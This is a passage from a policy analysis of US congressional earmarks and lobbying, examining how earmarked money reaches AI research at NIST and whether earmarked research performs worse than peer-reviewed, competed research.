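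- For-profit companies can't receive them.
- Senators must post their requests on their own websites.
- The full list must be online for at least 48 hours before the Senate votes to take up a bill or to adopt the final version negotiated with the House.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, must check a sample of the projects.
- For 2026, the committee also limited how many requests a senator could make to certain subcommittees.

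Senators can also object to an earmark that was in neither chamber's bill but appears in the negotiated version. Waiving the objection takes a three-fifths vote. This protects against last-minute additions by negotiators, which were common under the old system.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Tracking Congress's FY2026 Earmarks* calls the new names a euphemism and argues that the money is still awarded for political influence instead of merit. NIST, which has to administer hundreds of these projects, describes the new process as more transparent. Both can be right, because disclosure lets voters find out who wanted a project and who benefits, and a mayor's letter of support shows that the project is popular locally, but neither shows that a university's research is better than what another university would have done with the money. Nobody has compared the two.

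GAO's audit *Community Project Funding/Congressionally Directed Spending* (2026) counted about $39 billion for more than 20,000 projects in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. By the end of fiscal 2024, agencies had committed 61 percent of the money and paid out only about 16 percent, GAO estimated, partly because Congress had approved the 2024 projects only that spring. Sixty percent of recipients reported difficulties, such as managing the timetable. An auditor can use such data to check whether a laboratory bought its equipment, but not whether the experiments were worth doing.

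### Where earmarks reach AI research

The 2026 spending bill for commerce, justice and science, which covers both NIST and NSF, contained more than $1.7 billion in earmarks, Federal Budget IQ reported, or a little over 2 percent of the bill. That doesn't break the Senate's 1 percent limit, which applies to discretionary spending as a whole. The earmarks are in a few accounts:

| Account | Earmarks in fiscal 2026 |
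|---|---|
| Justice Department grants for crime prevention and victim services | $538 million |
| NIST research | $405 million |
| Justice Department grants for police technology | $401 million |
| NIST construction | $258 million |
| NASA support services | $58 million |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Most of the remainder |

More than half of the money therefore goes to policing and justice projects. The important account for AI research is NIST's. *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (NIST, 2026) reports that this account's $405 million pays for 239 projects, which works out at about $1.7 million each. Congress told NIST to oversee the recipients as carefully as it would any other outside partner. NIST can check that a university spends the money properly, but it has no say in which university gets it.

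These projects make NIST look richer than it is. Almeida called the agency the "standout winner" of the year's science budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST officials, shows that the agency's total rose by $690 million from 2025 to 2026. Earmarks rose from zero to $663 million, which was 96 percent of the increase. Funding for NIST's own research fell by $13 million. For this reason, the budget tracker in AIP's *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) normally leaves earmarks out of its charts.

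Congress seems to fund the earmarks separately from the laboratories' budget. NIST's research funding was $857 million both in 2024, when the same account carried $223 million in earmarks, and in 2025, when the account carried none. But the bill's total spending is capped, so the $405 million could in principle have gone to something else, including CAISI.

At least 18 of the NIST projects have artificial intelligence in their titles, and together they cost more than $25 million, over twice the maximum Congress allowed CAISI. The University of Alabama in Huntsville got about $4 million for an AI research facility for space and defense. City of Hope, a cancer center, got almost $2 million to use generative AI for cancer prevention and early detection at its site in Georgia. Several awards were for exactly $1,031,000, including those for an AI center at the University of Maryland, an AI cybersecurity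 center at Palm Beach State College in Florida, and an "Artificial Intelligence Innovation Lab" run by a housing charity in California.

None of the 18 is clearly an earmark for AI safety research. No title mentions alignment, interpretability or testing AI systems for dangerous behavior. Four come fairly close, and received between $1 million and $3 million each:

- Grand Valley State University's West Michigan Trustworthy AI Consortium
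- Old Dominion University's Center of Excellence in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, in Virginia
- Michigan Technological University's program for "safe and secure" AI in manufacturing
- The University of Tulsa's project on "cooperative and secure" physical AI systems, a term that usually means robots and other machines

It is hard to tell from a title what researchers will do, so some of these projects may include work on robustness. The public explanations for the Grand Valley earmark suggest broader aims. Representative Hillary Scholten, a Michigan Democrat who requested the $1.03 million, spoke about AI's effect on manufacturing, small businesses, health care and job training, according to Government Technology.

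News coverage of the announcement, such as WGVU News' *GVSU secures $1.03 million in federal funding for new Trustworthy AI Consortium* (2026), also mentioned preparing students for careers. These are reasonable goals for a regional university, but they are mostly about adopting AI well and only partly about preventing serious harm from it.

NSF's research account has no listed earmarks, so a legislator who wants to give AI money to a particular university has to look elsewhere in the bill. But the 2026 statement does guarantee at least $49 million from the account for LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory that Caltech and MIT operate for NSF. This provision names a facility and a sum, much as an earmark would, but it protects an existing NSF commitment. If Congress treated an AI safety center the same way, the center could start with a competitive grant and later become very hard for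 NSF to close.

Earmarks could also reach AI research through other spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY 2026 Congressionally Directed Spending* links to separate project lists for energy, health and education, among others. It has no list of funded projects for the defense bill, which funds DARPA and its share of AI Forge. Legislators may still influence Pentagon spending less formally. *Congressionally Directed Spending (Earmarks) Explained*, by fedbudgetguy, links to a February 2026 article by the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense about "backdoor earmarks" in the Pentagon budget.

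According to a June 2026 Politico headline listed on the same page, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, promised to protect earmarks under new rules that put political appointees in charge of approving grants. If the White House keeps that promise and the rules take effect, a university's earmark would be safer from those appointees than a grant won in open competition.

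## What lobbying and committee seats buy

Legislators benefit politically from obtaining federal money for a local laboratory. If Congress gives a university $5 million, most of the benefits go to one district, where the university hires staff and its president publicly thanks the member. Taxpayers across the country share the cost, at about a cent and a half per person, so hardly anyone elsewhere has a reason to object. Political scientists call this kind of spending distributive politics. Scholars think earmarks help members win re-election (Savage 2009), and some approve of them because they "grease the wheels" of the legislative process.

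The member also has to be able to claim credit. Law, Miller and Tonon (2005) point out in *Earmarked*, a study of agricultural research, that legislators get no credit for money distributed by a formula. Similarly, under merit review, a senator who creates an AI safety program can take credit for the program but not for any particular award. The main benefit of safety research, less harm from AI, also goes to everyone, so it wins fewer local votes than a new building or a job training center. That may be why the AI earmarks of 2026 went mostly to other subjects.

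Presidents of both parties, who answer to a national electorate, have generally opposed earmarks, according to Law and colleagues. The current White House seems friendlier to earmarks, judging by Vought's reported promise to protect them.

### How agricultural research opened to earmarks

The Department of Agriculture accidentally created its own earmark problem. In 1963 it asked Congress for broader power to make research grants, because scientists disliked the detailed work plans that its contracts required. One House member asked whether the department wasn't "getting along pretty well right now". Congress nevertheless passed Public Law 89-106 in 1965 without a roll call vote. The law let the secretary of agriculture make grants to almost any organization or individual without holding a competition.

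Nobody used the new power until fiscal year 1969, when Senate appropriators set aside $1 million for cotton research and $400,000 for soybean research. Seven of the Democrats on their subcommittee, including the chairman, came from southern states, where cotton was a major crop. These "special grants" grew from 2 percent of the department's support for outside research in 1970 to 15 percent in 2002. The share distributed by formula fell from 87 percent to 52 percent, although competitive grants account for part of that decline.

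The appropriators usually put their choices in nonbinding report language, which Congress doesn't vote on line by line. So they didn't have to trade votes with the rest of Congress, as legislators who want local projects usually do. The department could have ignored these recommendations, but an official told Law and colleagues that it never had, for fear of a smaller budget later.

Law and colleagues model this as a game that appropriators and the department repeat every year. The appropriators choose a large or small budget, and the department chooses whether to fund the appropriators' projects. Suppose a large budget without earmarks is worth 10 to the department, a large budget with earmarks 8, and a small budget without earmarks 5. If the department complies, it gets 8 every year. If it defies the committee, it gets 10 once and 5 every year after. With these numbers, the department does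 better by complying as long as officials value next year's result at more than 40 percent of this year's.

The explanation makes sense only if officials care more about the size of their budget than about controlling all of it, which fits what the official told the researchers. The 2005 paper assumes the opposite, that the department prefers a small budget without earmarks to a large one with them. Under that assumption the threat wouldn't work, because the department would welcome the punishment.

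States with members on the agriculture appropriations subcommittee received more in special grants, according to Law and colleagues' comparison of all 50 states in nine fiscal years from 1984 to 2002. In 1984 dollars, a state received about $360,000 more a year if one of its senators sat on the subcommittee, and $177,000 more if a House member did. A state with both received a further $497,000, for a total advantage of about $1 million. The average state received $711,000. The comparison controls for seats on the committees that write farm law but not for the size of each state's farm economy, so some of the advantage may exist because farm states seek those seats and also have more agricultural research to fund.

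Special grants proved difficult to reform. In 1977 Congress introduced a kind of peer review for them but let applicants choose their own reviewers. Officials said the department had never denied a grant on scientific grounds. In 1998 the Senate's agriculture committee created a separate competitive program, and the appropriators cut the rest of the agriculture budget by the same amount. They then redirected the new program's money to special grants.

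NSF and the National Institutes of Health mostly escaped earmarking. Law and colleagues attribute this to the agencies' early commitment to peer review and to pressure from universities and doctors to preserve it. An AI safety program could avoid earmarks or attract them. If Congress let an agency make grants for AI testing to any organization, without mentioning competition, it would give future appropriators the same opening to earmark funds, even if nobody intended that.

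### What universities gained from lobbying

Universities are good subjects for a study of lobbying because, as nonprofits, they can't fund political action committees or organize voters, so lobbying is almost their only way to influence Congress. Since 1995, the law has also required lobbyists to disclose what their clients spend. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) uses these disclosures to estimate how much earmark money a dollar of lobbying brings in.

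Their data cover 2,382 institutions from 1997 to 1999, or 7,146 yearly observations, only 423 of which include any lobbying. The universities that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 for each dollar spent. That ratio isn't the return on lobbying, because some of these universities would have received earmarks anyway. For example, a university with a famous laboratory might attract money and also be able to afford a lobbyist.

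de Figueiredo and Silverman dealt with this in two ways. They first adjusted for differences between universities, including the National Academy of Sciences' rankings of departments, enrollment, doctoral programs and medical schools. They also adjusted for the wealth and education of the district, and for the legislators' politics and alma maters.

They then used instrumental variables, which affect how much a university lobbies but have no other connection to its earmarks. One was the university's overhead rate, the percentage that the government adds to a grant for buildings and administration. A higher rate makes an earmark more valuable and leaves more money for lobbyists, but few politicians would know the rate. The other was the university's lobbying in the previous year.

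Both instruments have flaws. Universities with expensive laboratories tend to have high overhead rates, and those laboratories may attract earmarks for reasons other than lobbying. Last year's lobbying is a poor instrument if lobbyists build relationships that help win earmarks in later years. Dropping it roughly doubled the estimates.

Almost every version of the analysis had the same pattern. Lobbying brought in next to nothing unless one of the university's own legislators sat on an appropriations committee. The published version, *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), reached a similar conclusion but reported the effect differently:

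| Measure | No appropriator | Senate appropriator | House appropriator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earmark money per lobbying dollar (2002) | About zero | $11 to $17 | $20 to $36 |
| Earmark money from one additional dollar (2002) | About zero | $1.00 | $1.29 |
| Increase in earmarks from 10 percent more lobbying (2006) | Little or none | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent |

The 2006 effects look much smaller mainly because they describe what happens when a university that already lobbies spends a bit more. The $11 to $36 figures are averages over all its lobbying spending.

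By the 2002 estimates, a university that spends the average $125,726 on lobbying and is typical in every other way would receive $110,000 in earmarks, less than it spent, if none of its members of Congress sat on an appropriations committee. It would receive $1.6 million if one of its senators did, or $2.9 million if its representative did. In the Senate case, lobbying accounts for about $1.4 million and the seat alone for about $100,000.

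Suppose the university raises its spending by 10 percent, or about $12,600. Using the 2006 estimate for the Senate, the university's earmarks rise by 3.5 percent of $1.6 million, or about $56,000. That is roughly $4.50 for each extra dollar, compared with about $6.40 for the House. These figures are approximate because they combine two versions of the study. But a newspaper column about the forthcoming version, quoted in the blog post *Rent seeking in academia* (2005), also put the return at more than $4.50 with an appropriator and $1.56 without one. The published return on an extra dollar is therefore smaller than the 2002 averages but larger than the 2002 figures for an extra dollar.

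The 2002 figures also depend heavily on de Figueiredo and Silverman's assumption that earmarks rise with the logarithm of lobbying spending, so that each extra dollar brings in less than the one before. At average spending, this formula makes the average return about 12 times the return on the next dollar, regardless of the data. It also implies that the first $350 of lobbying produces half of the total effect, which is hard to believe. When they instead assumed that earmarks rise in a straight line with spending, having an appropriator added about $12 to $14 to the return on every dollar. There is fairly strong evidence that universities with an appropriator profit from lobbying, but the exact return on an extra dollar is uncertain.

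Changes in committee membership provide a rough check. After North Carolina lost its seat on the Senate committee in the 1998 election, its universities lobbied more but their earmarks fell by half. Arizona gained a seat and its earmarks rose by 41 percent. But Arkansas's earmarks rose after it lost its seat.

Later research also finds that lobbying works, though the estimates vary. McKay and Lazarus (2023), in *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying*, followed more than 5,000 colleges over 12 years. A college that lobbied in a given year could expect 54 percent more earmarks and 24 percent more earmarked money, with an additional benefit if its lobbyists had worked in Congress. But colleges may hire lobbyists in the years when they have a promising project, which would exaggerate the effect. The Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise's *The Returns to Lobbying* describes a study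 that found local governments got a return of about $5 for each extra dollar they spent on lobbying before the 2011 earmark ban.

Universities can lobby for earmarks without thinking they are a good way to fund science. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, supports peer review but lets each member decide whether to seek earmarks. In Collins's *Earmarks Undermine Peer-reviewed Research Credibility*, Silverman recalled an Ivy League president whose university had renounced earmarks. Its medical school lobbied for them anyway, and the president said he couldn't control it.

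### Who benefits from the new earmarks

Nobody appears to have repeated these estimates with earmarks made since 2021. Newer work is mostly about who receives the money, and committee seats still seem to matter. Seven of the ten members with the most earmarked money in the House spending bills for 2026 were Republican appropriators, according to Roll Call's *Republicans, appropriators dominate House earmarks* (2025). Harold Rogers, who chairs the subcommittee that funds NSF and NIST, came second with $141 million. His two largest projects were highways, so members who control science funding don't necessarily use their earmarks for science.

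Party matters too. The average Republican senator obtained 47 percent of the money they requested for 2026, and the average Democrat 26 percent, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026). This may be because Republicans held the majority. But a senior appropriator can do well in the minority. In 2022, when Democrats ran the Senate, the biggest earmarker in Congress was Richard Shelby, the top Republican on the Appropriations Committee, with $647.9 million. That included $76 million for a medical school in Alabama, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges, Cops, Airports Among Earmark Winners in 2022 Funding*.

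Universities and colleges received about $2 billion of the $16 billion in earmarks for 2026, according to *Democrats and Republicans approve university earmarks, just not the same way* (Aguilar-Smith and McCambly, 2026). Twenty-four senators requested a total of $636 million for universities they had attended. The older study also found an alma mater effect. In one of its models, having a graduate on the Senate committee was worth an extra $617,000 to a university. Payne's *The Effects of Congressional Appropriation Committee Membership* likewise found that a university's federal research funding depends partly on its location and on whether a legislator attended it.

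Earmarks seem to redistribute money from the best research universities to other large ones that have medical schools and helpful legislators. In de Figueiredo and Silverman's 2002 estimates, each top-ranked department lowered a university's earmarks by about $50,000, which gives some support to the argument, sometimes made by defenders of earmarks, that they spread money beyond the elite. But having a medical school raised a university's earmarks by at least $1.4 million in the same estimates. Aguilar-Smith and McCambly also found that well-endowed research universities received far more than community colleges and institutions that serve many minority students.

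### What AI lobbyists ask for

Spending on AI lobbying dwarfs the government's budget for AI testing. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* breaks down the second quarter of 2026 by company:

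| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies spent more than $18 million in three months, while Congress allowed CAISI at most $10 million for the year. The companies' spending covers all their interests, not just AI.

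The companies mostly want favorable rules, not research grants, and for-profit companies can't receive Senate earmarks anyway. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A lobbying executive quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* said OpenAI concentrated on copyright, energy and infrastructure for its data centers. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI companies were also lobbying on antitrust by the third quarter. Lobbying overlaps most with research funding on safety standards, because CAISI helps write the guidelines and tests that companies may later have to meet.

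The companies also spend heavily on elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, as Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. That is four times CAISI's annual maximum. Leading the Future, a rival group with links to OpenAI, helped defeat a New York candidate whom Anthropic-affiliated groups had supported. Critics in Congress suspect that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hinder competitors. None of this spending is obviously meant to influence research grants, but the winners will vote on the budgets of CAISI and NSF.

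Universities have a more direct interest in research budgets. The AAU's 71 members spent over $37 million on federal lobbying in 2025, or a little over $500,000 each on average, up from $28.1 million in 2024, according to AcademicJobs' *Surge in Higher Education Lobbying*. AI was one of several subjects they lobbied on, and Times Higher Education's *Research universities spent millions on lobbying in 2025* (2026) also lists international students and financial aid. Some lobbyists ask for AI safety money without naming a recipient. One filing, congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, includes support for "NSF and NIST investments in secure AI".

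### Lobbying for a program or for a recipient

The clearest recent example of lobbying for a program line is a letter about CAISI. On April 21, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and Rogers's subcommittee. They asked Congress to maintain and increase the $55 million for AI work at NIST, including the $10 million for CAISI. They argued that NIST's technical standards and tests would build public trust, protect the public, and help American companies compete.

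The letter's signers, who include Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the safety research group FAR.AI and the software company Workday, don't request money for themselves. CAISI awards no grants, so none of them could win one from its $10 million. Some might benefit in other ways, since a software company could gain from common standards and NIST might spend some of the other $45 million on work with universities. But these benefits are much less certain than an earmark.

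Lobbying for a program differs less from lobbying for a particular recipient when few organizations can win the money. If 200 groups have an equal chance of funding from a $20 million grant program for AI safety research, the program is worth an average of $100,000 to each. That is less than universities that lobbied spent on it, on average, in the 1990s, so each group would prefer to let others do the lobbying. If only four groups qualify, the program is worth an average of $5 million to each, and lobbying for it is almost as profitable as lobbying for a $5 million earmark.

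In the 1990s, according to de Figueiredo and Silverman, only the top 50 to 100 research universities and their associations lobbied for larger science budgets. They could expect to win a good share of any increase. Most other institutions that lobbied sought earmarks.

Some areas of AI safety research are closer to the four-group case. Testing the newest models, for example, may require computing power, security arrangements and the developer's cooperation, which few outside groups have. If those groups ask Congress for a program to fund such testing, they are partly asking for money for themselves, though they may be right that the work is important.

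A competition still offers some protection that an earmark doesn't, because NSF could reject all four proposals, or a fifth group could form and submit a better one. But a committee that receives such a request should find out how many organizations could realistically apply, and whether the people asking for the program plan to apply themselves.

### Lobbying as a source of information

Lobbying can inform legislators as well as pressure them. Legislators and their staff decide on hundreds of subjects, and a lobbyist can tell them about a laboratory or a technical problem that they would otherwise miss. Some of the university evidence fits this view. When de Figueiredo and Silverman excluded 84 leading research universities, the estimated effect of lobbying an appropriator grew by 23 percent in the Senate and 36 percent in the House. Legislators presumably know less about lower-ranked universities,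 so a lobbyist has more to tell them.

The same study also shows the limits of this defense, because lobbying mainly helped universities that an appropriator represented. If appropriators had used lobbying mainly to find the best research in the country, universities in other states should have been able to persuade them too. Legislators may have learned which local project to support, but they had little reason to look for a better one elsewhere.

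Information could be especially valuable for AI, because the technology changes quickly and few members of Congress have technical training. But the companies, safety groups and universities that supply it all have interests of their own. Even the CAISI letter requesting an increase didn't name a figure or explain how many more experts or tests the money would buy, details the appropriators needed.

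## Whether earmarked research is worse than competed research

James Savage, a University of Virginia political scientist, dates the first earmark for academic research to 1977, when Tufts University obtained one. By 2000, nearly 200 universities and colleges shared more than $1.1 billion in earmarks, almost 10 percent of federal funding for university research, according to Savage (2001) in *Nosing for cash in Congress's trough*. The National Academies, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Association of American Universities (AAU) have all condemned the practice. Much of their case concerns research quality. Applied to AI safety, it depends on four claims:

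1. Panels of experts can tell better research proposals from worse ones.
2. Earmarked research is less productive than competed research, meaning research that won its money in an open competition.
3. Earmarks take money and staff time away from competed research.
4. AI safety research is similar enough to other fields for all this to apply.

People can also oppose earmarks for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Randy Cunningham, a California congressman, went to prison for taking bribes in exchange for defense earmarks, as Savage recalls in *The Administrative Costs of Congressional Earmarking* (2009). A university that never had a chance to apply for the money also has a fair complaint, even if the funded research is good.

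### Whether panels can pick the better proposals

In the largest test, Li and Agha (2015) compared review panels' scores for more than 130,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the research later produced. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a grant's score was one standard deviation (a typical distance) worse than the average for funded grants, the research had 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents.

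That result supports merit review less than it seems to, because NIH now rarely funds a proposal that scores outside the top 20 percent. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in the data that had scored that well. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Among grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

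The average difference is larger than the 1 percent figure suggests. Citations fell by about 9.6 for each percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more citations than one at the 15th. The median grant had about 128. A funder that makes thousands of grants would want a gain of that size, even though it is a poor guide to any single grant. But some of the gain may be an artifact, because Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and the more recent grants tended to have better scores.

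*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, a smaller study of 227 biomedical grants from 1999 to 2006, had similar results. Better-scoring grants received significantly more citations, but citations varied a great deal among grants with similar scores.

All of these studies follow only the proposals that won, which is a serious limitation. The 227 grants came from 2,063 applications, according to *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, and nobody knows what the other 1,836 would have produced. This matters for earmarks because they skip the whole screening process, not just the ranking at the top. Fang and colleagues accept that panels can distinguish sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* offers some support for this. Pairs of reviewers reached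 the same funding decision on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. Part of this gap arises because the scoring scale had a much wider range for failing scores than for passing ones.

Disagreement of this kind limits how reliably any panel can score applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's scores, meaning the share of the variation that comes from differences between applications, at between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability, but the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability.

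NSF uses far fewer reviewers. An early study of NSF reviews, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found that a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The average of three reviewers would then have a reliability of 0.38 to 0.64, and the average of two would have a reliability of 0.29 to 0.54. If the old figures still hold, NSF made its scores less reliable when it began to accept two reviews instead of three.

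Finding better reviewers might not help much. In Norway, reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so consistently harsh or lenient reviewers weren't the main problem. Some disagreement is also useful, since two specialists may notice different flaws.

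Reviewers may also mark down unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), using 150 proposals on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the applicants' names. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, a difference of about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale.

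Random assignment makes the result about closeness fairly convincing. The result about novelty is weaker, because an experimenter can't assign novelty at random, and Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse bets. But NIH's actual decisions show a similar pattern. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and found that riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, with a greater penalty for new investigators. The pattern held for all four of their measures of risk, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work.

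Averaging reviewers' scores may be part of the cause. Agencies typically go by the average score, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks, according to *Choose Your Moments*, a study of biomedical researchers. A proposal that two reviewers love and one hates can lose to one that all three quite like. NSF's program officers can correct for this because they don't have to follow the scores.

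Money awarded outside review panels may not pay for bolder research. In a Japanese comparison described in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), projects that won competitive funds were more novel on average than projects that universities paid for from their internal block funding. The advantage held only for high-status scientists. For low-status scientists, competitive funding was associated with less novelty. Earmarks are different from block funding, but a legislator who wants good coverage in the local newspaper has little reason to pick an unusual project.

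Review panels probably screen out weak proposals fairly well, but they are poor at ranking the good ones. Fang and colleagues see this as a reason to consider a lottery among the top 20 percent. It is a weak reason to let an appropriator choose, because nobody has shown that appropriators rank proposals better, and an earmark also skips that screening.

### Whether earmarked research is less productive

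Nobody seems to have measured the research output of the earmarks Congress has made since 2021, so the evidence comes from older ones. Payne's *Do Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* examined whether 217 universities published more articles, or more-cited ones, as their earmarks grew from 1980 to 1998.

Most of the earmarks paid for laboratories, institutes and other things that last for years. Payne therefore added up each university's earmarks over time and treated the total as a stock of capital. Payne adjusted for permanent differences between universities and for nationwide changes from year to year. An improving university might win earmarks and publish more for the same reason, so Payne also used federal research money per article at similar universities in other regions as instrumental variables.

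Payne had two counts of earmarks. Savage compiled one from spending bills and committee reports, and the *Chronicle of Higher Education* compiled the other by asking agencies what they had paid out.

| Earmark data | Extra articles per $1 million | Articles per year, after an average earmark | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, 1980–96 | 21 | Up 11 percent | Down 9 percent |
| *Chronicle*, research and development, 1990–99 | 22 | Up 7 percent | Down 31 percent |
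| *Chronicle*, facilities only, 1990–99 | 41 | Up 14 percent | Down 57 percent |

Payne concluded that earmarks increase the quantity of research but lower its quality. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. If a university publishes 7 percent more articles and nobody cites the new ones, its average citations per article fall by about 6.5 percent. The estimated fall of 31 percent would require the university's other articles to lose citations too. For facilities, uncited new articles could explain a fall of about 12 percent, but the estimate is 57 percent. Only the estimate from Savage's data can be explained by the extra articles alone, and then only if they received about a tenth of the usual number of citations. An earmark might distract good researchers from their earlier work, but it is unlikely to cut a whole university's citations per article by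 more than half. The estimates probably also reflect something other than the effect of earmarks.

Another reason for caution is that the two counts of earmarks matched poorly even for the same years, and Payne found no obvious explanation. When Payne treated each earmark as a one-year payment instead of part of a stock, the results from the *Chronicle* data reversed, and earmarks were associated with fewer articles and more citations per article. In agriculture, where many earmarks paid for small, separate projects, earmarks had no clear effect on either measure. Payne also acknowledged that earmarked research may be more applied, and so lead to fewer academic publications. Finally, the equations relate a university's publications to its earmarks but not to its competed grants, so they can't show what the same money would have produced in a competition.

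The Department of Energy's Hydrogen Program allows a more direct comparison, because until 2011 it included both earmarked and competed projects. Kok, Faems and de Faria (2022) studied 321 of them, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Are politically-selected research and development projects always inferior?*. Expert reviewers gave the earmarked projects considerably lower scores, but they didn't consistently do worse in publications or patents.

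Kok and colleagues found some signs that the reviewers were biased against earmarked projects. Bias is possible, since many scientists disapprove of earmarks, but there are other explanations. The NIH studies show that scores predict publications weakly even without earmarks, so a mismatch between the two isn't surprising. The reviewers may also have noticed things that publications and patents don't capture, such as whether a project was useful to the rest of the program.

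The study covers one program in one applied field, and finding no consistent difference among 321 projects doesn't prove that there was none. The program also limited the damage a bad choice could do, because every earmarked project had to be about hydrogen. A legislator who can choose any subject might do worse. Kok and colleagues argue only that opponents of earmarks can't assume the research will be inferior, and they accept that there may be other reasons to keep politicians out of these decisions.

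Some earmarked projects do receive scrutiny. Payne notes that an agency may ask the university for a proposal and can sometimes reject it. A researcher named Kausch, whose earmark the Department of Energy oversaw, told The Scientist that officials at the University of Rhode Island first wanted a preliminary proposal from him. He then had to file quarterly reports, which he called the most intense reporting he had faced on any grant. As a recipient, though, he had an interest in describing the oversight as strict.

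Earmarked research is still somewhat more likely than not to be worse on average, because it skips a screening process that probably works. Neither study establishes this, though, and the one that directly compared earmarked and competed projects found no consistent difference in results.

### What earmarks displace

When Congress caps total spending, every earmark displaces something. Whether it displaces competed research depends on where the money comes from.

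In 1983 Columbia University sought and got an earmark for a new chemistry building. Columbia's president argued that the earmark didn't compete with peer-reviewed programs, because the government's peer-reviewed program for facilities "had ceased to exist", as quoted in *Pork Barrel Science* (1999), a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Savage's book on academic earmarks. Federal support for research buildings had indeed almost disappeared by then, but the money for Columbia's building came from Department of Energy funds intended for Yale and the University of Washington.

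The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy and Marine Corps, is the best-documented case. In fiscal year 2007, about $535 million of its $2.235 billion budget went to more than 250 earmarks. Congress paid for the earmarks from within the Navy's total budget instead of adding to it. The office had 310 staff to manage its $1.7 billion core program. It received no extra staff for the earmarks, and Congress wouldn't let it charge an administrative fee on them. If staff time were proportional to money, the earmarks would have taken up the time of about 74 of the 310 staff.

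Savage learned much of this from interviews with officials, who may have exaggerated the burden because they resented the extra work. But the budget figures alone suggest that the burden was considerable. Research also wasn't always the main purpose of the earmarks. A senior contracting officer said companies wanted them as a way into the Navy's much larger purchasing budget.

NIST's own research funding was the same in 2024, with earmarks, as in 2025, without them, but agricultural appropriators moved money from a competitive program to earmarks. Earmarks displace some competed research, but not dollar for dollar, and in some years perhaps very little.

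Competing for grants also takes time, which supporters of competition tend to leave out. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each NSF proposal. At 2.3 proposals per award, that is about 267 hours for each grant, with more than half spent on proposals that fail. A university that gets an earmark avoids some of this work, but it often pays a lobbyist instead. Columbia paid $90,000 for one earmark of $1 million.

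### The capacity-building defense

Defenders of earmarks argue that the competition for grants is unfair. According to Savage, about 50 universities receive more than half of federal research grants. A university needs good laboratories to win grants, but it may never be able to build them without grants. An earmark can pay for the first laboratory, after which the university can compete on equal terms. Senator Russell Long of Louisiana told the Senate that universities had their own brand of politics, and that he would rather depend on his colleagues on the Appropriations Committee than on "one of those peers".

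The complaint has some merit. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a funding competition in which applicants who scored just above the cutoff later received more than twice as much money as those who scored just below it. The two groups can't have differed much in quality, so a little early luck had large effects. Some of the applicants who missed the cutoff stopped applying.

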